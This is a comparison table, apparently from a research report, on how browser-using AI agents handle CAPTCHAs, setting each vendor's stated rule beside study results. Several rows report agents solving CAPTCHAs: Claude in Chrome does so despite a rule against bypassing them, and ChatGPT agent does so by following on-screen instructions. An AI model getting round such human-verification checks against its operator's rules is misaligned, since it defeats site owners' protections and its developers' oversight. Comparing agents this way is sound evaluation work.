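| Claude in Chrome | Prohibits "bypassing captchas" | Refused Prosopo 20 times, but also passed it with Sonnet 4.5 (Fayolle and colleagues) | Good that it often refuses; weak on how often, because the number of attempts is unclear |
| ChatGPT agent | None specific to it; OpenAI promised in January 2025 that Operator's users would take over | Completed Prosopo when told to follow on-screen instructions (Fayolle and colleagues) | Fair that it proceeds when told to; none on how often it hands back |
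| Comet | No published rule found | Declined to fill in login forms (Ousat and colleagues) | None on CAPTCHAs, since it objected to the login |
| Skyvern, hosted | Advertises CAPTCHA solving | Passed reCAPTCHA v2 (Ousat and colleagues); timed out at Prosopo (Fayolle and colleagues) | Good that it tries; weak on its success rate |
| Browser Use, hosted | Advertises CAPTCHA solving | Failed hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 (Ousat and colleagues) and Prosopo (Fayolle and colleagues) | Fair that it fell short of the promise; two studies agree |
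| Agents built with Google's computer-use tools | Sample instruction forbids solving CAPTCHAs; sample code asks for confirmation | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56% of reCAPTCHA v2 challenges (Roundtable) | None on policy, since the test measured the model's ability |
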